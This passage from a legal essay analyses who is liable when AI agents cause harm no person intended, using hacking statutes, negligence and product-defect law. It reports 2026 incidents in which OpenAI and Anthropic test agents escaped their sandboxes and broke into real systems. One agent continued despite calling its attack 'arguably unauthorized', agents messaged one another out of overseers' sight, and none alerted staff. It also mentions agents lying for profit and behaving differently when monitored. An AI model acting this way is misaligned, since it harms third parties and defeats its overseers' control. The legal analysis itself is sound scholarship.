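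The fall from 40 to 2 does not by itself establish intent, because the warning may have stopped the agent from lying for profit or may have made it read the report more carefully. The expert could test these explanations by changing other facts. If the false claim becomes rare when cracked heaters sell for the same price as sound ones, profit was probably the motive. If the claim is just as common when the inspection report is missing, the agent was probably repeating a sales phrase without regard to the report.

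Even a complete set of reruns cannot show why the agent made the false claim in the original sale. Of the 40 bad runs, 25 might result from weighing the lost discount and 15 from misreading the report, and the original claim could have had either cause. American evidence rules generally bar using a person's tendency to do something as proof that he did it, although such evidence may be admissible on intent or absence of mistake. Those rules concern people, so a court would more likely treat reruns as it treats tests on a product. The customer would have a much stronger case on intent if the developer had run the same test before the sale, seen 40 false claims and released the agent unchanged, because a person would then have known about the problem.

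### What can go wrong with a rerun

American courts usually admit an experiment meant to recreate an event only if its conditions were substantially similar to those of the event. This is hard to achieve with language models, which normally choose each word partly by chance. A single rerun therefore proves very little, and in a long task an early difference can change everything that follows. An expert can reduce the randomness to make the results repeatable, as Young did, but 100 reruns may then produce the same sequence of actions without showing how likely the original sequence was.

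The expert also needs to rerun the same model with the same instructions, tools and stored memories. Developers update and withdraw models, sometimes within months, and a successor may behave very differently. According to Newsroom America, Vaid showed Claude Opus 5.5 an accepted shortcut in 84 trials and it identified the faulty test every time, while other models were much easier to mislead. If the shop's agent ran on a model that no longer exists, reruns on its replacement are weak evidence about the sale.

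The conditions of a rerun also include the other party. *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulation in which six AI agents trade coffee for 90 simulated days, found that misconduct depended on the counterparty as well as on the agent that proposed it. The expert can replay the customer's messages only until the agent gives an answer that differs from the original, and then someone has to invent her reply.

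A model may also behave differently because it detects a test. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) includes a pricing experiment in which some agents' instructions state that the government is monitoring them for collusion. An expert could run the heater agent with and without such a sentence. If its behaviour changes, the ordinary reruns may understate how often it lies when it detects no monitoring. If its behaviour stays the same, it may have been treating every run as a test. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) similarly points out that a model's fabricating supplier bids and ignoring refunds in a simulation does not prove that it would do so in a live business.

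Each side will also be tempted to try many wordings and show the judge only the one that best helps its case. Vaid registered his experimental plans in advance, and a court could similarly require the experts to agree on the changes, the number of runs and the definition of a harmful act before they start.

### Missing records

In the heater case, the shop probably has the chat and the sales records. The company that supplied the agent may have the tool calls, and the model's developer may have the full trace, though customers sometimes see only a summary of it. Yao points out a conflict of interest in that the firm most likely to face liability often controls the main evidence.

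In American federal courts, a party must generally preserve evidence once it reasonably expects litigation. The shop must keep its logs once the customer's lawyer writes, and probably once it hears about the burn. If it deletes logs every 30 days and the customer complains after 60, it may have broken no duty. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can order measures to cure the harm if a party carelessly loses electronic records it should have kept. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable (an adverse inference) only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them.

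English judges have more latitude in drawing adverse inferences. In *Royal Mail Group v Efobi* (2021), a case about absent witnesses, the Supreme Court treated such inferences as a matter of common sense that depends partly on whether the witness was available. The same approach would suit missing logs. EU product liability law has its own disclosure duties and presumptions.

Yao would require whoever controls the logging to keep tamper-evident records, and would treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design. Such gaps could also justify an adverse inference or shift the burden of proof. The proposal goes further than federal Rule 37(e), which applies only to records that existed and were lost, because it also covers records that a firm never created. Without a rule like this, a developer could protect itself by recording nothing.

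One objection to adverse inferences is that they would punish small operators who never controlled the logging. A heater shop that rents an agent for a monthly fee gets whatever records the supplier chooses to provide. Larger firms struggle too. Tech Policy Press reports that nearly 80 per cent of organisations using autonomous AI cannot trace in real time what their systems are doing. A presumption against all of them would reflect the state of the market for AI agents more than anybody's intent.

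Yao's proposal partly answers this objection because it applies to the party that controlled the logging, which in the shop's case is the supplier. Control is less clear when a hobbyist runs free software on his own computer, since he could have kept full logs but may not have known that he needed to. A fair court would ask whether the operator could have kept the record at reasonable cost and had reason to think it would matter. It should draw the inference against a shop that switched off logging after its first complaint, but not against one whose supplier offered no logs.

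The court should also limit the inference to what the missing record would have contained. If the record of tool calls is missing, the court can presume that the agent opened the inspection report, but not that the manager wanted to deceive anyone, because no tool call would have recorded that. Where nobody kept a record and nobody was at fault for its absence, there is no one against whom the court can properly draw an inference, and Yao accepts that strict liability would serve the victim better.

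## Unauthorised computer access when no human intended it

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, and the two firms published much of the evidence themselves. It shows the agents working step by step towards systems they had no permission to use, with no sign that any employee wanted them to. Hacking laws generally require intent or knowledge, so the break-ins are the hardest real test so far of whose state of mind counts.

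### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to stay in closed environments without internet access, but it ran them with weaker safeguards than its public models have. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Agents that got stuck found a way onto the internet and went looking for answers, and from 10 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

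One agent wrote in its reasoning that it was attacking a third party and that "This is arguably unauthorized", but continued in order to get the solution. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of about 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI and none did.

Some staff had seen warning signs. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. In early July the agents' activity took down an internal service, and a security team opened an incident, closed one route and rebuilt the service. OpenAI then restarted the tests. It says the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the agents' message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

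Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day, apparently to ask whether OpenAI was among the victims. This is good evidence that the people asking did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, staff linked the alert to the intrusion the next day, and the company disclosed the link on 21 July.

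### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic said in a statement of 30 July, quoted by Willison (2026), that it had reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents involving six of them, the earliest in April. Each agent had to break into another machine on a fictional network and retrieve a secret. Anthropic had told the agents that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the firm that built the tests. The agents entered the real systems of three organisations, and Anthropic's staff didn't know until the July review.

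In a July statement quoted in noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic attributed the break-ins mainly to a "harness and operational failure" and not to the models' alignment. In September it added a fourth incident and concluded instead that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

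The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking law, creates crimes and also lets victims sue. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, describe its main offences, which have different mental elements:

- To take information unlawfully, a person must intentionally access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the authorisation she has.
- To commit computer fraud, she must also intend to defraud.
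- To be guilty of sending damaging code, she must send it knowingly and intend the damage.
- Under section 1030(a)(5)(B), she must intentionally access a computer without authorisation, but need only be reckless about the damage.

These offences are hard to apply to an engineer who starts a test and expects it to stay inside the company. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a Justice Department rule that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have known on 11 July that its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for such hacks under the current statute.

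Cohen and colleagues think section 1030(a)(5)(B) might apply to a firm that turns off safeguards and runs a model skilled at hacking with even a limited internet connection. Doing so may well be reckless, but in this offence recklessness applies only to the damage, and the access itself must still be intentional.

The two precedents they cite are of limited help because both defendants chose to access other people's machines, whereas OpenAI's staff chose to run agents on OpenAI's own machines. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a student released a self-copying program that crashed computers across the early internet. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction although he had not meant to cause damage, because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no permission to use. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court in Georgia accepted that a car owner had adequately alleged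 intent where Porsche had deliberately sent a remote software update that caused unintended damage.

A victim who sues under section 1030(g) must show damage or loss from a violation, so she must prove the same intent, though to the lower civil standard. Section 1030(g) also excludes claims for negligent design of software. Hugging Face could probably prove its losses easily, but it could not sue under the CFAA over a carelessly built model.

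### Ohm's testimony

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that the Hugging Face attack had exposed gaps in the law on cyberattacks. He said that if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in the reports on the incident, they "would read like a criminal indictment". The CFAA requires a person to act intentionally, and according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm said that legislators wrote such requirements for human perpetrators.

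Ohm substitutes a human employee for the software. An employee who broke into Hugging Face to pass her employer's test would herself have the necessary intent, and her employer might then be vicariously liable. Software has no legal state of mind to attribute to the firm, so the case against the firm has to start with a person who had that intent, and nobody has identified one.

Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that he pointed to state negligence and product-liability claims, and to laws against unfair or deceptive practices, as ways the law might still reach OpenAI. He also asked Congress for new legislation. According to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, he suggested amending the CFAA so that consumers could sue developers and deployers when an AI agent commits a cyberattack.

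### California's statute and trespass to chattels

California's computer-access law, section 502 of its Penal Code, is easier to satisfy. It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes access to one, so a firm need not do the hacking itself. Somebody at the firm must still know the relevant facts, but under the Penal Code's definition of "knowingly", that person need not know that the act is illegal. The law would probably cover a manager who saw that agents were inside Hugging Face's servers and let them continue, even if she thought it was lawful research. It is much less clear that it would cover her if she knew only that agents sometimes escaped.

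Trespass to chattels is the common-law tort of intentionally interfering with someone's movable property, such as a car or a server. The defendant must intend the contact, but need not intend harm or know that the property belongs to someone else. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent mass emails criticising Intel to its staff. The California Supreme Court ruled for him because electronic contact is a trespass only if it damages a computer system or impairs its working. Agents that take over servers come much closer to meeting that requirement than emails do.

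The claimant would still have trouble proving intent. OpenAI's staff started the agents but did not intend them to enter anyone else's systems, so OpenAI is in a similar position to the man whose robot mower unexpectedly crossed onto his neighbour's lawn.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires both an intention to gain access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised. The table compares these laws.

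| Law | What someone at the firm must intend or know | If she honestly thought the computer belonged to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA, taking information | Intend access without authorisation | No liability |
| CFAA, reckless damage | Intend access without authorisation and be reckless about damage | No liability |
| California section 502 | Know that she is accessing the computer, or causing access, without permission | Probably no liability |
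| Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Intend access and know that it is unauthorised | No liability |
| Trespass to chattels | Intend contact with the machine | Still liable if the contact did enough harm |

### Knowledge from earlier incidents

Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first firm whose agent escaped could plead ignorance, and that letting it happen again is at least "knowing". Ryan Calo of the University of Washington doubts that a criminal case would succeed. But according to Tech Policy Lab, which he co-directs, he thinks that proving someone could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

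Calo's point is about anticipation, which falls short of knowledge. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs were bad, or about 1 in 23,500. If Anthropic repeated them all under the same conditions, and every run carried the same independent risk, it could expect about six more bad runs, and the chance of having none would be roughly 1 in 400. Anthropic would then be practically certain that its agents would break in somewhere, but would have no reason to expect a break-in from any particular run and no idea who the victim would be.

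American tort law would probably not call that intent, because the substantial-certainty test requires a particular victim or a small group. A court applying a hacking statute might be less strict, since the Computer Misuse Act, for one, does not require the intent to be directed at any particular computer. But a firm that discovers such a problem normally changes the conditions, which makes the old rate a weaker guide to the next run, so Kajunju's argument is strongest against a firm that knew the rate and changed nothing.

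Wilful blindness is another way to establish knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. This doctrine suits California's "knowingly" better than the CFAA's "intentionally". In 1986, Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the CFAA's main access offences to exclude mistaken and careless access.

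OpenAI's decision to restart the tests after the July outage is the best evidence for a claimant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes OpenAI's admission that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

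According to OpenAI, one team saw the internet access in May and different people restarted the tests in July. If nobody passed the warning on, that is carelessness. A court might be willing to pool the two groups' knowledge, but even together they knew only that agents could reach the internet, not that the agents would break into another company.

The rule on later knowledge in *Quoine* would help a claimant only if someone had knowingly left the faulty system running. OpenAI had tried to repair its system before restarting, and it began stopping the tests on 19 July, when the alert came. A claimant would need evidence such as an email from early July in which someone with authority over the tests wrote that agents were still reaching outside systems and that the runs should continue anyway.

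### LASST v. OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. CNBC reported that the suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit.

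Section 502 lets the owner or lessee of the computer bring a civil action, and LASST is neither. It therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private claimant challenge a business practice that breaks another law. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke section 502 by accessing Hugging Face's systems, taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant".

A claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as the work was not just preparation for the lawsuit. OpenAI may well argue that a group founded to litigate about technology was only doing its usual work.

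According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges both that OpenAI's agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". With the first allegation, LASST asks the court to treat a program's state of mind as the company's, which no common-law court is known to have done. The second is legally conventional, but LASST would need evidence of what particular people knew, and would have to get most of it from OpenAI.

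LASST also relies on California's AB 316, which bars the defence that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint's conclusion that OpenAI, as both developer and deployer, "is thus responsible". That conclusion goes further than the statute. AB 316 removes a defence, but a claimant must still prove each element of her claim, and knowledge is an element of section 502. OpenAI can therefore argue that none of its people knew, without relying on the barred defence.

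LASST seeks a court order rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, and from unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm. If agents broke out again and no employee knew, OpenAI could argue that it had not violated the first prohibition because it had not knowingly accessed anything. An order requiring specific precautions, such as cutting the test machines off from every outside network, would be easier to enforce.

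OpenAI accepts that the incident was serious but calls the suit "completely without merit". No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

### Believing that it was a simulation

A mistake of fact could explain what Anthropic's agents did, but mostly not what OpenAI's did. Suppose a security firm tells a human tester that she is working on a practice network with no outside connection, and she breaks into a real company. If she believes what she was told, she has not committed the main CFAA offence, because she does not know the facts that make her access unauthorised. Her mistake is no defence to trespass to chattels, just as a hunter who shot a dog he took for a wolf was still liable.

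Her position gets worse if she notices customers' real names in the files. If she carries on without thinking, she is careless. If she suspects the company is real and avoids checking because she wants to finish the exercise, a court could find wilful blindness. Anthropic concluded in September that its models discounted the signs. A human tester who did the same would fall somewhere between carelessness and wilful blindness, depending on how seriously she had taken the signs before dismissing them.

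None of this applies directly to Anthropic, because the law never treated the program as the offender, so the program's belief cannot excuse the firm. The staff's belief is the relevant one, and they also thought the tests were isolated. Their mistake makes it very hard to prove that anyone intended or knew of unauthorised access, but it does not show that they took reasonable care. The staff had told the agents that there was no internet access, and someone could have checked whether this was true.

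Human testers who did what OpenAI's agents did would probably be more culpable than testers who did what Anthropic's did, because several of OpenAI's agents wrote that they were outside the scope of their task. The firms themselves differ much less in intent, since neither firm's staff are known to have wanted the break-ins or noticed them while they were happening.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a different kind of incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute did not intend those actions, but the model had internet access by design, so the institute could not claim to have thought the test was isolated. It had knowingly accepted more of the risk, and any inquiry into recklessness would start with the institute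 as operator, not with Anthropic as developer.

### Consumer protection without intent

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can avoid most of these difficulties because it does not have to prove intent to show that a business practice is unfair or deceptive under the FTC Act. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A firm's claim that its systems are safely contained can be deceptive even if the firm believed it.

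Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, rejects the idea that autonomy should protect a company. He said on 25 September 2026 that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan treats this as the clearest statement on the subject by an administration official. The remark best fits a firm whose agent carries out an instruction to deceive customers. OpenAI, however, told its agents to solve a test and they did something else, so the FTC would need to rely on how OpenAI designed and supervised the test.

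Zweifel-Keegan reports that the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The inquiry reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumers' data and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding more details and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

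The FTC would have to show an injury to consumers, and Hugging Face is a company. But the agency has often protected small businesses, and it could point to the people whose data Hugging Face holds. Ferguson objected to the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he thought unfairness required proof of substantial injury. He could distinguish the two cases because Rytr's customers would have misused the tool, while OpenAI ran its own agents. Victims cannot sue under the FTC Act, and the agency usually cannot fine a firm for a first unfair practice, so an order about future tests is more likely than compensation.

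### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Roll Call, it would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy agents to commit crimes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, instead describes the test as whether a developer failed to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking skills. The difference would matter to Hugging Face because recklessness, unlike a test of reasonable limits, would require proof that someone at OpenAI was aware of the risk.

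A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, so nobody would need to investigate who saw the message board in May. Ohm's narrower proposal would apply strict liability only where AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, so Hugging Face would probably have no claim.

Several other bills would regulate firms without changing who has to intend what:

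- The SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined in November, would require developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, with civil penalties for violations.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a firm to shut down a dangerous model. Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives the maximum penalty as $20 million per violation.
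- A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would have a federal standards agency write largely voluntary standards for AI agents. In Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), Gottheimer says the aim is to help companies know "exactly who's behind them".

The White House and many Republicans prefer to rely on existing law. At a House hearing on 2 December, Representative Eric Burlison named the CFAA as one statute that might already be adequate, although its intent requirement makes it one of the weakest choices for these incidents. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, made a better case. He argued that the incidents "trace back to human decisions", because people built the test environments, issued the credentials and set the objectives (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).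 Chilson would hold those people to a standard of reasonable care, which does not require that anyone intended a break-in.

None of the bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed. House Democrats have promised investigations and new rules from January.

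## Negligence and product defect without proof of intent

A claimant who cannot show that anyone meant an AI agent to do harm can still sue the people who built or ran it carelessly, or the firm that sold it with a defective design. Hugging Face, for example, could argue that a reasonable firm would have sealed off its tests, without having to prove what anybody at OpenAI knew about the break-in.

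Negligence is likely to be the main claim. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects contracts to allocate most AI losses in England and negligence to be the main framework for the rest. Ramakrishnan gives negligence a similar role in American law for developers of large general-purpose models, although much of the earlier scholarship preferred other rules.

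### What reasonable care requires

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) gives the example of a household AI agent that starts a fire by turning on an electric stove while the resident is asleep. Suppose the resident had told the agent to keep the house above 18 degrees, and it turned on the stove because the boiler had failed.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) writes that a software developer normally has a duty to build reliable software and a duty to explain how to use it safely. An operator's duty comes from its relationship with the victim, as with a doctor and a patient, or from creating a risk of physical harm. Using AI does not by itself create a special duty. The operator may be careless in choosing an unsuitable system, failing to supervise it, or continuing to rely on it after it has gone wrong.

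American courts often weigh precautions with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Omitting a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent, which is the reduction in the probability of a loss multiplied by the size of that loss.

Suppose such stove fires happen once a year in every 50,000 homes with the agent, and each does $300,000 of harm. The expected loss is $6 per home a year. The developer could make the agent ask before it turns on the stove in an empty kitchen. At 50 requests a year and five seconds each, that would take about four minutes of the resident's time, worth $1.40 at $20 an hour. If the requests prevented four fires in five, they would save $4.80, so a developer that left them out would be careless.

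If the system asked for approval before every action, 20 times a day, responding would take her ten hours a year, worth about $200. She would probably also start approving requests without reading them, a problem Herbosch calls alert fatigue. Reasonable care therefore means asking about the few actions that could do serious damage.

### How general the foreseeable harm must be

The case may depend on which of two accurate descriptions of the agent's conduct the court adopts. The developer will say that nobody could have foreseen an agent using a stove as a radiator, while the resident will say that anybody could have foreseen an agent using an appliance dangerously to meet a target.

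Courts have reached different results when a foreseeable type of injury happens in an unforeseeable way. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the defendant liable because burns from the lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cover slipped into a vat of very hot liquid, which erupted and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because his employer could have foreseen only a splash.

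The closest analogy to an AI agent is *Jolley v Sutton* (2000). A council left a rotten boat on its land, and the obvious risk was that children would climb on it and fall through. Two teenagers instead propped it up with a car jack to repair it, and it fell on one of them. The House of Lords held the council liable because it should have foreseen that children would meddle with the boat and get hurt. Like those boys, an AI agent may use an object in a way the object's owner never considered.

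In most American states, foreseeability can matter at three stages. A judge considers it when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty of care. A jury considers it when deciding whether the defendant was careless, and again when deciding proximate cause, which is whether the injury was close enough to the risk that made the conduct careless. Abungu, a research affiliate of the Institute for Law and AI, thinks the jury stages already work well because they do not require anyone to have foreseen the exact injury.

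The difficulty arises at the duty stage, where states treat foreseeability differently. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider it there, while New York courts look closely at the facts of each case. Abungu gives the example of a hospital agent that wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. In a state like New York, the developer could argue that no one could have foreseen that particular scheduling error, and a judge might end the case before a jury heard it. Abungu proposes that, when deciding duty, judges treat any personal injury from an autonomous agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable.

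The justification is that unpredictability results from what Abungu calls abstraction choices. Developers choose complex models because they perform better than simpler ones that people can understand, and they choose to give a system a goal and let it find the means. Because they accepted unpredictability in return for performance, they should not be able to use it as an excuse.

This is a good argument for imposing a duty, but it does not show that a developer breached one. Choosing a less predictable system can be reasonable, for example if it detects more tumours than a system whose rules a doctor can read.

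One objection is that misuse, misalignment and malfunction cover almost every way software can injure someone, so the duty test would exclude almost nothing. Abungu replies that the proposal covers only personal injury, and that a developer could still show that it took care or that the injury was too remote. The reply is sound on liability, but more developers would have to pay for a trial before they could win.

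The objection is stronger when a jury has to decide whether the developer was careless. It is always foreseeable that an agent may do something harmful, but an engineer cannot tell from that what to change. If the risk is described as the agent turning on a heating appliance with nobody in the room, there is an obvious precaution. A court could therefore describe the harm in just enough detail for a reasonable developer to have acted on it, and the resident would not have to show that anyone had imagined the boiler failing.

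Herbosch also thinks it is enough to foresee the category of harm, partly because existing systems perform specific tasks, so their likely errors are easy to identify. That reasoning was more convincing for the systems of 2025 than it is for an agent that can write code, spend money and publish articles in one afternoon. Herbosch accepts that more autonomous systems might make even the category of harm hard to predict.

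### Published incidents

Each published incident makes similar incidents easier to foresee. A developer that released a blogging agent in January 2026 could have said that an unprompted attack on a named person was a remote possibility. That would be difficult to maintain after the MJ Rathbun post in February. Negligence depends on what a reasonable developer would have known, so the claimant need not prove that this developer had read about the case. However, an attack on a software maintainer does little to make a different kind of harm foreseeable, such as an accident involving a stove.

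Incidents also provide probabilities for the *Carroll Towing* formula. If each of the six Anthropic test runs that broke into real systems did $100,000 of harm on average, repeating the whole set of tests under the same conditions would have an expected cost of $600,000, far more than the cost of checking whether the test network was closed.

Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, points out that the companies best able to predict harmful behaviour currently have the least incentive to investigate it. Publishing an incident report can weaken that incentive further, since the report helps future claimants. American evidence rules bar claimants from using a later safety improvement as proof of earlier fault, but many courts do not extend that protection to the investigation report. Rane proposes that regulators require testing and disclosure before consumers use a system, so that firms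 gain no advantage by keeping quiet. Responsibility would then depend on what each party could have known about the system's tendencies and how that party acted on the knowledge.

### The defences that AB 316 leaves

California's AB 316, which bars the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, took effect on 1 January 2026. It expressly leaves a defendant free to present:

- evidence on causation, for example that faulty wiring started the fire;
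- evidence that the harm was not foreseeable;
- evidence that another person or company was at fault;
- any other affirmative defence, such as that the claimant sued too late or knowingly accepted the risk.

A developer can also still show that it tested the agent properly.

AB 316 bars the defence that the agent acted by itself, but a developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. If a court requires the exact sequence of events to be foreseeable, the two arguments are nearly the same, and AB 316 changes little. If only the general kind of overreach must be foreseeable, the developer has to explain why it did not guard against it.

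### Design defect and the safer alternative

The resident could also sue the developer for selling a defective product. Under the American Law Institute's third Restatement on products liability, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". Some courts instead or also ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

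The alternative can be a limit on the agent's actions rather than a model that never makes mistakes. For the stove, it could be a permission that lets the agent turn the stove off but not on, or a request for confirmation first. For an agent that manages files, it could be a 30-day recycle bin in place of permanent deletion. Such limits prevent a harmful act regardless of why the model chose it, so no one has to understand the reason.

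Yao describes existing products that show such limits are feasible. Claude Code can require approval before it edits files or runs commands, and OpenAI's Codex has similar controls. Yao criticizes these controls for being based on technical risk, when large payments, harm to outsiders and the publication of factual claims also matter legally. A developer whose product already requires approval to change a file will find it hard to argue that requiring approval to turn on a stove was impractical.

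A warning that "this agent may operate appliances unexpectedly" may not be enough, because it gives the resident no way to control the risk while she sleeps. But a limit that defeated the product's purpose, such as a ban on controlling any appliance, would not be a reasonable alternative.

As Herbosch notes, this test is so close to negligence that liability for a defective design is not really strict. Liability for manufacturing defects is strict, because it applies when a product departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. Herbosch suggests treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help victims, but because no dataset covers every way a product can be misused, courts would have to distinguish flawed data from data that lacked an example of the situation that arose.

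Under negligence or product liability, the claimant must also prove causation, which can be hard because even a well-built agent sometimes makes harmful mistakes. Suppose the agent causes three fires per 100,000 homes and a safer design would have allowed one of them. The chance that the safer design would have prevented this particular fire is two in three, which is enough in a civil case. If the safer design would have allowed two, the chance is one in three, and the claim fails. Without better evidence about her own fire, the resident has to show that the poor design more than doubled the risk. Herbosch would consider extending a doctrine, used mainly in medical cases, that compensates patients for a lost chance of recovery.

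### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Product liability applies only if the system is a product, and courts have often treated information and software as services. The best-known American ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to the app's fictional characters.

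On 21 May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed, including those for negligence and product liability, but dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions within it. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

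In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The ruling remains one trial judge's decision on whether the complaint's allegations, if true, stated a valid claim.

Judge Conway's distinction may suit AI agents better than chatbots. An agent's permission to spend money or operate a stove is plainly part of the product's design, whereas a companion chatbot does its harm through words. The ruling is less useful against a firm that uses its own system. A product claim against OpenAI over the agents that broke into Hugging Face would be difficult, because OpenAI ran the agents itself and did not sell them.

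### Yao's standard of care

Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard would make several of these precautions compulsory for developers. It requires four features:

1. Before an act that is irreversible, affects outsiders, or has serious financial or legal consequences, the system describes the act and obtains confirmation.
2. When someone may rely on its advice, the system shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
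3. During a long task, and especially before entering a sensitive area, the system checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal. It might have to renew its permissions or work within a limit on tool calls.
4. The developer or operator that controls the records keeps a tamper-evident interaction log.

Yao illustrates the second feature with *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Yao thinks the developer might be liable for negligent misrepresentation if the interface had presented the cases as retrieved from a legal database, but that the lawyers would be mainly at fault if they had ignored a label saying the cases were unverified.

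The standard is simple to apply because a judge can check whether a product has these features without deciding whether a neural network behaved reasonably. That simplicity could also make it too easy to satisfy. An agent that asks "Proceed?" 40 times a day has a confirmation step, but its user may have stopped reading the requests. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to such requests and that researchers still need to test the safeguards. A court should therefore consider what information the request gave the user and how often users refused.

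The stove agent would fail the standard on the first feature alone. No court is known to have adopted it, but a claimant could already cite its four features as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do.

### When negligence is enough

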